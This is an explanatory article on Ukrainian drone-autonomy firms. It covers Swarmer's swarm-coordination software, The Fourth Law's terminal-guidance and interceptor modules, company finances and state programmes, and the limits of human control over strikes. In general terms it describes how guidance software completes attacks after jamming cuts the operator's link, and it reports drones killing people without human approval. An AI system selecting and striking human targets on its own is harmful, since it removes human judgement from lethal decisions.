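# Kyiv's drone autonomy startups: Swarmer, The Fourth Law and AI guidance for strike drones

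## The companies and what their products do

Since 2023, companies founded or operating in Kyiv have sold software and small onboard computers that do part of a drone pilot's work. They grew out of the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, in which both armies came to rely on small drones for reconnaissance and attack. Swarmer writes software that lets one operator direct several drones as a group. The Fourth Law makes a module that steers a single drone through the last stretch of its flight, to a target the pilot has already picked.

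### Scarce pilots and broken radio links

Much of the fighting relies on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that often carry explosives. A pilot flies each one by watching live video from its camera. This requires skill and a radio link that carries both the video and the pilot's commands.

Skilled drone pilots are scarce. Brett Velicovich, who heads the American drone maker Powerus, told Forbes that about 99 per cent of the success of an FPV strike depends on the operator, according to InternetUA's *Українська технологія для запуску роїв дронів зацікавила Пентагон* (2026). Powerus is a partner of Swarmer and has an interest in saying so, but evidence of the shortage also comes from Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm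 Vision*, he calls Ukraine's training throughput small, at 5,000 people in 2025, and adds that every operator also depends on drivers, communications specialists and people who assemble the bombs.

The link between drone and pilot fails for two reasons. Jamming, or radio interference, can cut or degrade it. The signal also needs a mostly clear line to the aircraft, so trees or a fold in the ground can block it when the drone dives at a vehicle behind them. Both problems come late in the flight. Pilots often lose contact to jamming in the last 500 metres, according to Litnarovych in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*, an article based on information from The Fourth Law. A pilot can fly well for many kilometres and still miss because the video cuts out in the final seconds.

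Jamming also blocks satellite navigation. Nazar Bihun, head of the Ukrainian guidance company NORDA Dynamics, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor for its article *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy* that GPS in Ukraine is too compromised to rely on. An FPV pilot with a good video feed can navigate by eye, but a drone that has to fly itself needs another way to hold its course.

### The founders

Both companies have roots in the household camera business. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a computer scientist trained at Kyiv Polytechnic, co-founded Petcube, which sells cameras for watching pets and throwing them treats. He stepped down as chief executive on the day of the invasion, according to DroneXL (2026). In November 2023, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, he started The Fourth Law to develop autonomy and a sister company, Odd Systems, to make thermal cameras, which detect heat and so work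 in the dark. The Fourth Law and Odd Systems also build FPV drones. The Fourth Law's name refers to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and a supposed fourth.

Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, led the Ukrainian artificial intelligence department of Ring, Amazon's smart doorbell company. He and Alex Fink founded Swarmer in May 2023, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Firm Swarmer Eyes Nasdaq IPO After $15M Funding Boost*. Kupriienko told The Air Current, in *Company profile Swarmer*, that the company aims to build a distributed operating system for robots. Other companies build the drones, and Swarmer adapts its software to each model, which takes a few weeks to a few months.

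### A flight with TFL-1

The Fourth Law's main product, TFL-1, is an autonomy module, an onboard computer with software that a manufacturer adds to a drone. The pilot takes off and flies to the area as usual, searches through the camera and selects a target on the video. The software then locks on to the target, follows it in the incoming video and corrects the drone's course until it arrives. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in which a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock and the pilot let go of the control stick.

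Engineers call this last part terminal guidance. The Fourth Law gives its length as 500 metres. DroneXL notes that the New York Times put it at roughly 400 yards (about 370 metres), and Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives 500 to 1,000 metres for Lupynis-10-TFL-1, the company's own drone with the module on board. At its published top speed, that drone covers even 1,000 metres in less than a minute.

In that minute the pilot no longer has to keep a moving target in the frame, judge the dive or cope with video that breaks up. A person still has to find the target and decide that it is the right one. The module also runs on other makers' aircraft. On the Kolibri 10 Advance, a drone from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, it finishes the attack after the lock even if jamming cuts the operator off, as 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026)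 reported in July. If the link drops earlier in the flight, a separate cruise mode keeps the drone on its existing trajectory until the pilot regains control.

The company's artificial intelligence is narrow. It recognises images but does not understand a scene as an operator would. The company trained it on hours of combat footage to pick out things like vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Azhnyuk told NPR that it differs greatly from the models that run in data centres. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), says guidance software of this kind compares the camera's picture with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the motors or rudders accordingly.

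The guidance software can lose its lock if the target passes behind a building or into smoke, or it can follow another object that looks similar. Fog, darkness or glare can leave too little detail in the picture for it to track the target, although a thermal camera helps at night. A pilot who still has video might notice any of these failures. But customers buy the module for situations where the link is lost, and then nobody can correct the drone or call it off.

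A system error is likely to do less damage if the drone flies itself for only a short distance. Oleksandr Kovalenko, another military expert quoted by InternetUA, contrasts a drone that an operator has first brought to the target's area with one that must cover, say, 200 kilometres alone. He argues that an error on the longer flight could turn the drone into a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

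A second module, TFL-2, divides the work between operator and software in the same way for drones that drop bombs and return. The operator designates a target and switches on the attack mode. The software tracks the target, works out when to release the bomb, drops it, climbs away and returns control to the operator for the flight home. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* lists five stages that the company has planned, and these two modules cover the first two. The third stage, finding and engaging targets, would take over some of the work that TFL-1 leaves to the pilot. The last two are navigation without satellites and automatic take-off and landing.

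### A mission with Swarmer

TFL-1 makes each drone flight more likely to succeed, but every drone still needs its own pilot. Swarmer's software is designed to reduce the number of pilots needed per drone. In 2025, a Ukrainian officer whose unit uses the software described a common mission to the Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished as *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*.

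The unit sends one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs against a Russian trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage once they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers. Software on the drones determines which bomber releases its bombs and when, and it can reassign tasks if, for example, one battery runs low. A planner, an operator and a navigator run the mission, which the officer estimated would take nine people without the software.

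The human no longer has to fly each drone or coordinate several pilots over who goes first. How much else the software does depends on how the operator sets up the mission. Kupriienko told The Air Current that the operator can either select targets on a video screen for the drones to engage, or draw an area on a map and let the drones select targets inside it themselves. He reserves the second method for places where the operator feels confident that there are no friendly forces or civilians, and calls telling friend from foe a "core problem" of any military engagement. The safeguard in the second method is the operator's judgement, made before the drones arrive, about who is in the area, and that judgement depends on the quality of the operator's information.

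A swarm also has a weakness that a single drone with terminal guidance does not, because its drones must keep communicating with each other. Zak Kallenborn, a drone-warfare expert at King's College London, told the Journal that maintaining stable links between the aircraft is likely to be a challenge for every swarm. In early use, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network. Signals between drones flying close together are, however, harder for the enemy to disrupt.

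Swarmer sells its software under three product names, whose functions the Kyiv Post reported from the company's website. Styx is the command-and-control system, which people use to manage their units of drones. Minas coordinates the drones so that one operator can run several where jamming is heavy. Trident runs on the drone itself. The website said it protected stored data and video streams, while prospectus text reproduced by Renaissance Capital describes it as an embedded operating system for drones. Swarmer has since renamed it Swarmer OS. Writers outside the company sometimes use Styx for the whole package. All three products are software, though Velicovich says the system usually comes with a smartphone-sized device that can be added to existing drones.

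According to the prospectus, drones equipped with Trident, part of Swarmer's software package, fly with varying degrees of autonomy, depending on what each user wants. A drone can therefore carry Swarmer's software without flying in a coordinated group, so counts of Swarmer's activity may include uncoordinated flights.

### Swarms and mass launches

Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), reserves the word "swarm" for a group of autonomous systems that perform a common mission with limited human control, though news reports often use it for any large drone attack. A hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, but they come much closer to a swarm if they exchange information and redistribute targets after losses. Drones that follow synchronised plans without communicating are a middle case. They can look like a swarm from the ground, but all their coordination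 was planned in advance.

When defenders shoot down one drone in a swarm, another takes up its task, whereas the remaining drones in a salvo carry on as before. Veselov argues that, on the public evidence, Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed-type attack drones do not qualify as swarms, since the drones generally follow assigned routes. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, which sent 117 FPV drones against Russian bomber bases, does not qualify either, as its success came from long preparation and good timing.

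Sources disagree on whether Swarmer's technology counts as a swarm. Veselov says Styx shows elements of real swarm behaviour, such as dividing reconnaissance and strike roles and reacting to losses, but that too few drones are used in combat to have more than a tactical effect. Tollast, who is stricter, told the Journal that a full swarm could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting autonomously, though even a little autonomous teaming would impress him. In his later commentary for RUSI, he prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for current technology and says that swarms have not been used on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The Fourth Law, which does not yet sell a swarm, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that the word is overused and often refers only to basic coordination or visual identification.

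Much of the disagreement is about how large a swarm must be. The trench mission, with three aircraft, qualifies if a swarm is several drones that share information and divide tasks under one operator. If a swarm requires hundreds of drones, nobody in Ukraine has shown one in combat. Danylo Tsvyok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, gave a similar account in June in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), placing terminal guidance among the most prominent uses on the market and describing swarms as pilot projects that still need development.

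### Interceptors and rival kits

Steering an interceptor drone into another drone in the air is harder than steering a drone into a car on a dirt road, because the target moves fast and in three dimensions. Azhnyuk has said that the most difficult part is control, rather than seeing and tracking the target, and that control is hardest at high altitude, where the air is thin, the wind is strong and the Shahed leaves turbulence behind it.

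That probably explains why The Fourth Law's module for interceptors does less than TFL-1. It searches the thermal image for a drone and keeps a green outline around it, while the pilot flies the interceptor and chooses the direction of attack. Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones* says the module guides interceptors automatically, but the functions it describes only help the pilot spot the target, and the company lists automatic guidance as a future feature. On Zerov-8, the company's own interceptor, the system can detect a target up to a kilometre away in clear air but only 300 metres away in cloud, according to NextGen Defense, which also reported that autonomous interception was still in final testing.

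Other Ukrainian companies make products that compete directly with TFL-1. In 2025, Dwarf Engineering presented a module that, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones*, navigates over terrain, tracks an object and strikes it even after the link is lost. Lviv-based NORDA Dynamics sells a "last mile" targeting system named Underdog, the Odessa Journal reports. Bihun considers the flight before the last mile equally important, and thinks a drone under jamming should hold course and altitude without GPS and correct its path using visual data or measurements of its own motion.

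The defence ministry is promoting multi-drone control, which front-line units use to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. They take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them on one screen and takes manual control only for the final minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). TFL-1 divides the work the other way round. The ministry does not describe the system dividing tasks among the drones, a function that Swarmer's software adds.

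| Product | What the software takes over | What the human still does |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | Steering over the last few hundred metres; holding course if the link drops earlier | Flies to the area, finds and selects the target |
| TFL-2 | Aiming and timing the bomb drop, then climbing away | Designates the target, flies the drone home |
| The Fourth Law's interceptor module | Spotting and outlining the target | Flies the drone and carries out the attack |
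| Dwarf Engineering's module | Finding the way, keeping the object in view, striking after link loss | Sets the point to fly to in cruise mode |
| Swarmer's software | Dividing tasks, routes and timing among several drones | Sets the targets or the area, gives the command to engage |
| Multi-drone control | Planning routes and flying most of the way | Marks the area, flies each drone at the end |

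One aircraft can carry several of these functions. Swarmer gets terminal guidance from outside suppliers instead of developing its own, and also relies on suppliers for jamming-resistant communications and navigation without satellites. Kupriienko told The Air Current that it does this because different solutions suit different customers. A module like The Fourth Law's could therefore be part of a Swarmer system. Swarmer's software would assign a target to a drone, and the module would steer the drone into it.

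## Funding, revenue and ownership

Swarmer's shares trade on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, so the company must publish audited annual accounts, quarterly results and a notice, called an 8-K, when it signs a major deal. The Fourth Law is private and has disclosed neither its total funding nor the terms of its deals. Swarmer is easier to criticise because its losses are public while any losses at The Fourth Law are not, but this difference in disclosure does not mean Swarmer is the weaker business.

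### The listing

Swarmer raised $15 million from private investors in September 2025. In March 2026 it listed on Nasdaq, selling 3.45 million shares at $5 each for $17.25 million, or about $16 million after underwriting costs, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The shares closed at $31 on the first day, up 520 per cent, which benefited investors who had bought at $5 but raised no more money for Swarmer.

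Swarmer had about 11 million shares, so at $31 a share it was worth about $341 million, roughly 1,100 times its 2025 revenue of $309,920. Its net loss that year was $8.5 million. Even at the offer price of $5, it was valued at nearly 180 times revenue.

Investors in a young company are paying for future sales, so its order book is a fairer basis for judging the share price. At the listing, Swarmer reported $16.3 million of firm commitments, its term for signed contracts whose revenue it has not yet recorded. It reported another $16.8 million under memoranda of understanding, which usually record an intention to buy, not an obligation. Even if all of this money had arrived in one year, the first-day share price would have valued the company at about ten times its revenue.

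The small number of shares on sale probably helped push up the price. The offering covered less than a third of the company, and Michael Rapoport alone owned 1,095,000 shares on 18 March, roughly a tenth of the total, according to a disclosure form reproduced in *Insider filing report for Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026). The amended *Insider filing report* shows that he held 548,830 by 31 March. When so few shares change hands, a holder of that size can move the price, and a first-day close is weak evidence of what a company is worth.

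### A lost customer and a slow order book

Swarmer's early revenue depended heavily on one Ukrainian customer, Smart Machinery Solutions, and that income has ended. In Swarmer's first-quarter results (2026), revenue fell to $20,325 from $110,704 a year earlier. The company blamed the winding down of deferred revenue, which is money paid in advance and recorded as revenue as the work is done, from its historically largest customer. Swarmer said it expected no more revenue from this customer.

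Swarmer's revenue appears to have begun declining well before the listing, judging by its quarterly figures. The company recorded $248,910 in the first half of 2025, which leaves about $61,000 for the second half. Most of the annual revenue that investors saw in March 2026 therefore came from business that was already dwindling.

New contracts are meant to fill the gap. The largest that Swarmer announced in early 2026 is a licence deal with Meta Bureau, worth about $2.9 million according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It covers more than 16,000 software licences for SkyKnight drones, with options that could add $10.4 million, according to *Swarmer Raises $17.3M in IPO, Reports Q1 Net Loss* (2026). Without the options, the price is just under $180 per licence. Swarmer also gave the internet group Rakuten exclusive rights to distribute its software in Japan.

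Little of this shows up in revenue yet. Alex Fink, the co-founder who now runs the company, said on the first-quarter earnings call that this is because Swarmer works alongside hardware manufacturers, so its revenue follows the production and deployment of their drones rather than the signing of a contract (MarketBeat, 2026). If a manufacturer fitted the software to 1,000 drones a month, for example, a contract for 16,000 licences at $180 each would bring in $180,000 a month and take 16 months to complete. Any production delay would also delay Swarmer's income.

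This is a reasonable account of how licensing works, and it would explain a lag of some quarters. It also means that Swarmer does not control how quickly contracts produce revenue, because a drone maker that loses an order, runs short of parts or switches to other software can leave a signed contract partly unused. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $236,738, about 1.5 per cent of the firm commitments reported at the listing. According to Quartr's summary of the first quarter, the company expects revenue to remain volatile.

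### Results in 2026

| Quarter | Revenue | Gross profit | Operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $110,704 | $65,162 | $0.8 million |
| April–June 2025 | $138,206 | $82,030 | $0.9 million |
| January–March 2026 | $20,325 | –$19,599 | $4.5 million |
| April–June 2026 | $216,413 | $183,597 | $7.5 million |

These figures run to the end of June 2026; Swarmer's third-quarter release (2026) followed on 10 November.

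Swarmer's revenue in the second quarter was 57 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the first quarter had been so poor that revenue for the half-year was still about 5 per cent lower than in the first half of 2025. The net loss was $4.5 million in the first quarter and $7.3 million in the second, which together exceeded the loss for all of 2025.

Operating expenses account for nearly all of the loss. Swarmer spent about $5.66 million on administration and sales in the second quarter, roughly three times the $1.81 million it spent on research and development, according to *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million* (2026). The company attributed the increase to new staff, development, share-based pay and the cost of being a public company.

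Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of earning it, is the encouraging number in the table. Swarmer kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, because another copy of its software costs very little to supply. At that margin, it would need about $8.8 million in quarterly revenue to cover its second-quarter expenses, some 40 times its actual revenue for that quarter. It would have to sell close to 200,000 licences a year at the Meta Bureau price to reach that level.

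Until sales reach that size, money from shareholders covers Swarmer's costs. The company has an equity line, through which an investor buys new shares in stages at prices linked to the market. Swarmer had raised $26.8 million this way by 10 August 2026, according to Quartr, more than it raised from its listing. The high share price has helped Swarmer raise money, though each sale reduces existing shareholders' percentage of the company.

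The company held $25.3 million at the end of June and collected another $17.9 million from the equity line in the following weeks. It used about $7 million in the second quarter, judging by its cash balances for March and June. At that rate, the money would last roughly a year and a half, before the cost of any acquisitions.

### Ratel Robotics

On 10 September 2026, Swarmer agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer of unmanned ground vehicles, in what would be its first big acquisition. These remote-controlled or partly autonomous machines carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, clear mines or launch drones. Swarmer's announcement (2026) put the price at "up to $224 million", in cash and shares.

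Only part of the $224 million is certain even if the deal goes through. According to secwatch.observer's *Swarmer to acquire Ratel Robotics for up to $224M* (2026), an automated summary of Swarmer's 8-K filing, Swarmer would pay $7.2 million and 1,064,942 shares at closing. The sellers would receive up to another $7.2 million and 4,422,125 shares if Ratel meets targets for 2026 to 2028. The total reaches $224 million only if each share is worth about $38.20.

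| Payment | Cash | Shares | Value at $38.20 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At closing | $7.2 million | 1,064,942 | about $48 million |
| If Ratel meets its targets | up to $7.2 million | up to 4,422,125 | up to about $176 million |
| Total | up to $14.4 million | up to 5,487,067 | up to about $224 million |

Nearly four-fifths of the headline price depends on Ratel's performance, and all but $14.4 million depends on Swarmer's share price. The same package would be worth about $185 million at the first-day close of $31, and $42 million at the offer price of $5. Paying in shares lets Swarmer buy a much larger business without having the cash for it, but it heavily dilutes existing shareholders, since the 5.5 million new shares are half as many as the company had at its listing.

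Ratel is by far the larger business. Swarmer says that Ratel secured contracts worth $86 million in 2026, up to September, and that its products made up about 37 per cent of the 11 billion hryvnias ($247 million) that Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency spent on ground vehicles between 1 January and 18 April. That share comes to about $91 million, slightly more than the contract total. Rounding could account for the difference, but if both figures are roughly right, Ratel won nearly all of its orders for the year by mid-April. Its income may therefore depend on a few large state purchases, a risk Swarmer has already experienced by losing a customer.

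The purchase would also make Swarmer a hardware manufacturer. So far it has left drone production to others, and that neutrality helps it sell software to many competing manufacturers. Ratel makes vehicles and is developing two aircraft of its own, so some of Swarmer's customers could end up buying software from a rival. Fink defends the deal by arguing that ground vehicles can serve as a "universal launch-platform" for drones and interceptors, with Swarmer's software coordinating the whole group. By November the company was openly planning to sell complete systems directly, according to Swarmer's update on the acquisition (2026).

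The deal was still pending as of that update. Swarmer expects to close it in the fourth quarter of 2026, but first needs its shareholders to approve the new shares and Ukraine's competition authority to clear the purchase. Ratel's contracts and staff will not become part of Swarmer until the deal closes.

### Erik Prince and the move to Austin

The plan to buy other companies comes from Erik Prince, Swarmer's non-executive chairman and the founder of the American private military company Blackwater. In June 2026 he proposed to acquire or work with companies whose products had already been proven in combat. *Swarmer scoops up UGV maker Ratel Robotics* (Smith and Lunden, 2026) reports his argument that Swarmer could offer Ukrainian firms capital and foreign customers and make them less dependent on wartime orders at home.

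Prince has interests on both sides of another deal. On 21 August, Swarmer (2026) announced the formation of Vectus Air Defense Systems with him. Prince founded Vectus, and Swarmer is taking a 20 per cent stake. Because he is also Swarmer's chairman, shareholders have to rely on the other directors to judge whether the terms are fair, although a chairman with good contacts can bring a company opportunities it would not find by itself.

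Swarmer's management has also moved towards the United States. Co-founder Serhii Kupriienko stepped down as global chief executive at the end of July, four months after the listing. He remains on the board until 2029 but has no executive role, and nobody has replaced him. Fink is president and US chief executive. The company has its headquarters in Austin, Texas, and the American drone maker Powerus is one of its partners.

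Swarmer is legally and financially an American company, but its operations are still tied to Ukraine. It has teams there and in Poland and Estonia, and its sales pitch relies on the 100,000 combat missions it says its software has completed in Ukraine. Mykhailo Nestor, appointed chief product officer in 2026, spent seven years in the same job at the Ukrainian telecoms group Kyivstar.

Under the Ratel deal, Ratel's founder, Taras Ostapchuk, would keep running his business but report to Fink. Ratel, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has more than 300 employees and Swarmer about 200, so most of the combined workforce would come from Ratel. Ostapchuk and the three other sellers would also become substantial shareholders in Swarmer. Swarmer started in Kyiv and has an American head office, but its business still depends on Ukraine.

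### The Fourth Law

The Fourth Law has also raised outside money, though much less publicly. It raised its first round in 2025, which Startup Reporter covered in an article on the company's plans. In 2026 Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, took what the companies call a strategic stake, which usually means the investor wants a commercial relationship as well as a return. Neither company has disclosed the size of the stake, so it is unclear how much influence Axon has bought.

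On 1 December 2026, Yaroslav Azhnyuk announced that The Fourth Law would merge with its sister company, Odd Systems. The combined business keeps The Fourth Law's name and phases out the Odd Systems brand (Stanislavova, 2026, *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*). Roman Medvediev, who took over from Azhnyuk as chief executive of Odd Systems in October 2025, will run the camera division. Cameras and autonomy remain separate lines of business, and customers keep the same contacts.

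The merger changes little for customers, since the two companies already sold their products together and have supplied them for combat drones from about 200 manufacturers. They are merging mostly to increase production. Both companies say they cannot make enough cameras and guidance systems to meet demand, and they hope a single, larger firm can expand output faster, negotiate better terms with suppliers and spend more on research. Medvediev also says that one company can tune its cameras more closely to the guidance software.

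Ratel's sellers negotiated with an outside buyer, but Azhnyuk founded both companies in this merger. Even if the merger price had been published, it would therefore not have reliably shown what an independent investor would pay.

Azhnyuk says Odd Systems has made hundreds of thousands of thermal cameras, more than any producer outside China. At $50 each, a deliberately low estimate of the price, 200,000 cameras would have brought in $10 million since 2023, over 30 times Swarmer's revenue for 2025. Odd Systems has no public accounts, but if his production claim is right, it probably sells far more than Swarmer. That doesn't mean it makes a profit, because each camera costs money to build, unlike a copy of a program.

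The merged company's most expensive plan is to expand production of the sensors used in thermal cameras. In October 2026 the two firms started Project Foundation, a semiconductor venture based in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. It aims to quadruple Europe's output of thermal sensors and double America's within three years. Chip factories need a great deal of capital, and because total funding is undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell how much of it the company has, so the plan is best treated as an ambition for now.

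The companies have also signed a memorandum with Performance Drone Works, an American firm, to explore making cameras and sensors in the United States. They are developing an AI-equipped interceptor drone with Terma of Denmark and working with RSI Europe on drone production in Lithuania. Like Swarmer, The Fourth Law is expanding abroad, but its founder still leads it and it remains based in Kyiv.

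## Brave1, state approval and human control

A drone startup that wants Ukraine's armed forces to buy its product with public money often starts with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Brave1 can help a product reach soldiers, but separate defence ministry rules govern how much of an attack the software may carry out by itself.

### What Brave1 gives a startup

The Ministry of Digital Transformation built Brave1 on an existing state body, the Ukrainian Startup Fund, in 2023, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches platform for development of innovations in defense sector*. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who launched it, said at the time that the fund had more than 100 million hryvnias for grants. Fedorov is now defence minister, and the Ministry of Defence directs Brave1's technology priorities, according to the ministry's *One billion for explosives, low-cost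 missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*.

By September 2026, Brave1 had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth 6.2 billion hryvnias (about $139 million), according to ministry figures in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн*. Most of the money, 3.7 billion hryvnias, went to 34 winners of competitions for products such as missiles, air defence and autonomy, an average of about $2.4 million each. Brave1's main programme made 977 grants averaging about $53,000.

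Grants from the main programme range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias ($11,000 to $180,000), depending on the technology's maturity, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. The priorities include swarming systems and autonomous drones, the fields in which Swarmer and The Fourth Law work. A grant could help a small team build a prototype, but even the largest would have covered only about two days of Swarmer's operating expenses in the second quarter of 2026.

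For a company with a finished product, Brave1 Market is probably worth more than a grant. Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a Marketplace of the Latest Technologies for the Ukrainian Military* reports that Brave1 opened this online marketplace for military units in 2025. Drone sales there exceeded 35 billion hryvnias (about $790 million) in a year, according to РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*, a July 2026 interview with Andrii Hrytseniuk of Brave1. That is more than five times the value of all Brave1's grants since 2023.

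Brave1 also gives developers access to testing. Winners of its joint competition with NATO for defences against drones must put their products through trials on a platform called TEST in UKRAINE, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026).

The Brave1 Dataroom gives startups battlefield data that is harder to get elsewhere. Ukrainian defence companies train and check their algorithms in this secure environment, which uses technology from the American company Palantir, as Gosselin-Malo reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026). By June more than 100 companies were using it, according to УНН's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* (2026). Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* describes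 plans from November to merge it with another platform, Avengers Labs, partly to improve the detection and interception of Shahed-type drones. The Fourth Law also trains its software on combat footage, but whether any of that footage comes from the Dataroom is not public.

### The companies' ties to Brave1

Swarmer joined Brave1 in August 2024, fifteen months after its founding, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian miltech startup Swarmer sees its Nasdaq share price surge* (2026). Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, announced the company's filing to list on Nasdaq and described Swarmer as part of the Brave1 cluster. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian Swarmer startup raised largest defense investment since war began* explains that developers in Brave1 submit products for expert evaluation, grants and serial production. Membership can therefore lead to state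 support, but it does not show that the state has bought anything.

Less is documented about The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, and no date is public for either company joining Brave1. The Fourth Law presented its interceptor module, which typically works with an Odd Systems camera, to Militarnyi at the Brave1 Components exhibition. Brave1 Market also sells a drone that carries TFL-1.

It is unclear how much public money the companies have received. Grant totals are published without recipients' names. No grants to Swarmer, The Fourth Law or Odd Systems appear to be public, and neither do any direct state contracts with them. The state may still pay for their products indirectly. Swarmer licenses its software to drone manufacturers, and The Fourth Law supplies them with modules, so a state contract for the finished aircraft would be in the manufacturer's name.

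The state is also a potential competitor. The defence ministry licenses technology that the military developed, including terminal guidance for drones. A manufacturer could license that system instead of buying TFL-1.

### How the Kolibri 10 Advance reached the market

TAF Industries and The Fourth Law began working together in spring 2026 to put TFL-1 on a TAF drone. Azhnyuk announced the partnership on 15 July. Five days later, 24 Канал reported that the resulting drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, had been codified, meaning that the defence ministry had formally registered it for supply to the armed forces. Military buyers could already order it through DOT-Chain, a state procurement platform, and through Brave1 Market, where units can spend the e-points they earn for confirmed strikes.

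A few months is fast for a weapon, and earlier work probably helped. TAF had an airframe, and The Fourth Law had already taken its own drone, Lupynis-10, through codification with the same module. A startup with neither would first have to build and test a prototype, perhaps with a Brave1 grant.

Codification allows the armed forces to use a drone officially and the state to pay for it. Many products have not been codified. An older count in Digital State UA's *Brave1* lists more than 3,500 registered developments and just over 260 codified ones, roughly one in thirteen.

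Codification does not, however, show that a drone performs well in combat. A codified drone may still miss often under heavy jamming, and the state does not have to order it. The Kolibri's performance figures come from its makers, who did not explain how they tested it. Repeat orders on Brave1 Market would be better evidence, because a unit spending its own points has a reason to choose what works. Sales figures for the Kolibri do not appear to be public.

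### Who decides on a strike

The head of The Fourth Law's test team, who uses the call sign Stab, told NPR that humans select the target. The company also told Militarnyi that it will add an "automatic strike-decision mechanism" to its interceptor module. Whether these statements conflict depends on which part of the attack and which kind of target each refers to.

A drone strike involves selecting a target, approving the attack and steering the drone into the target. With TFL-1, the pilot does the first two in one step by locking onto the target. While the link to the drone lasts, the pilot can still change the aiming point or correct the attack. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot can no longer withdraw the approval.

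| System | Who selects the target | Who approves the strike | Who steers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | Pilot | Pilot, by locking on | Software |
| Interceptor module now | Pilot, with software pointing out drones | Pilot | Pilot |
| Interceptor module with the announced additions | Not specified | Software, at least in part | Software |
| Swarmer, with targets chosen on video | Operator | Operator | Software |
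| Swarmer, with an area drawn on a map | Software | Operator, in advance for the whole area | Software |

Digital State UA's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Reaches Nasdaq* explains that an operator sets a target and Swarmer's AI distributes the tasks. This government description fits the video method but not the map method, in which the human approves an attack without having seen each target.

The Fourth Law did not say whether its planned mechanism would only time the attack on a drone the pilot has already picked, or also determine whether to attack at all. Even giving it both decisions would be a smaller step than handing over strikes on people, since a Shahed has nobody on board and an interceptor does not have to tell a soldier from a civilian or recognize that someone is surrendering. A mistake could still destroy a friendly drone or endanger a crewed aircraft.

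Stab's assurance and the planned mechanism are therefore compatible if humans keep selecting ground targets and the automatic decisions apply only to drones in the air. But the company has not committed to that division. Azhnyuk told NPR that the technology can allow a user "to choose a target autonomously", and the third stage of the company's plan is software that finds and engages targets.

### Ukraine's rules and their critics

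Ukraine's defence ministry bans drones from operating with full autonomy, and a person must check the target late in an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026). But UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore have no published policy against which to check a particular product.

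If The Fourth Law's mechanism approved strikes without a person, it would appear to break the rule on interception. The company would have to keep a human confirmation step or wait for the ministry to change the rule. TFL-1 is a harder case because the pilot verifies the target when locking on, but nobody can verify it again once jamming has cut the video. TFL-1 complies if the lock counts as the final check. However, its main selling point, the ability to continue to the target without video, would conflict with a requirement that a person be able to check until the last moment.

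Ukrainian drones may also have gone much further than the rules allow. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago with no link to an operator and instructions to attack whatever they found. He said operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. There is no video from the attack, so the account rests largely on his word. UNITED24 Media called his statements the only evidence of soldiers killed without a human in the process. The Ukrainian news site ZN.UA, summarising a New York Times report in a headline, described a different case in which a drone with an AI system chose its own target and killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

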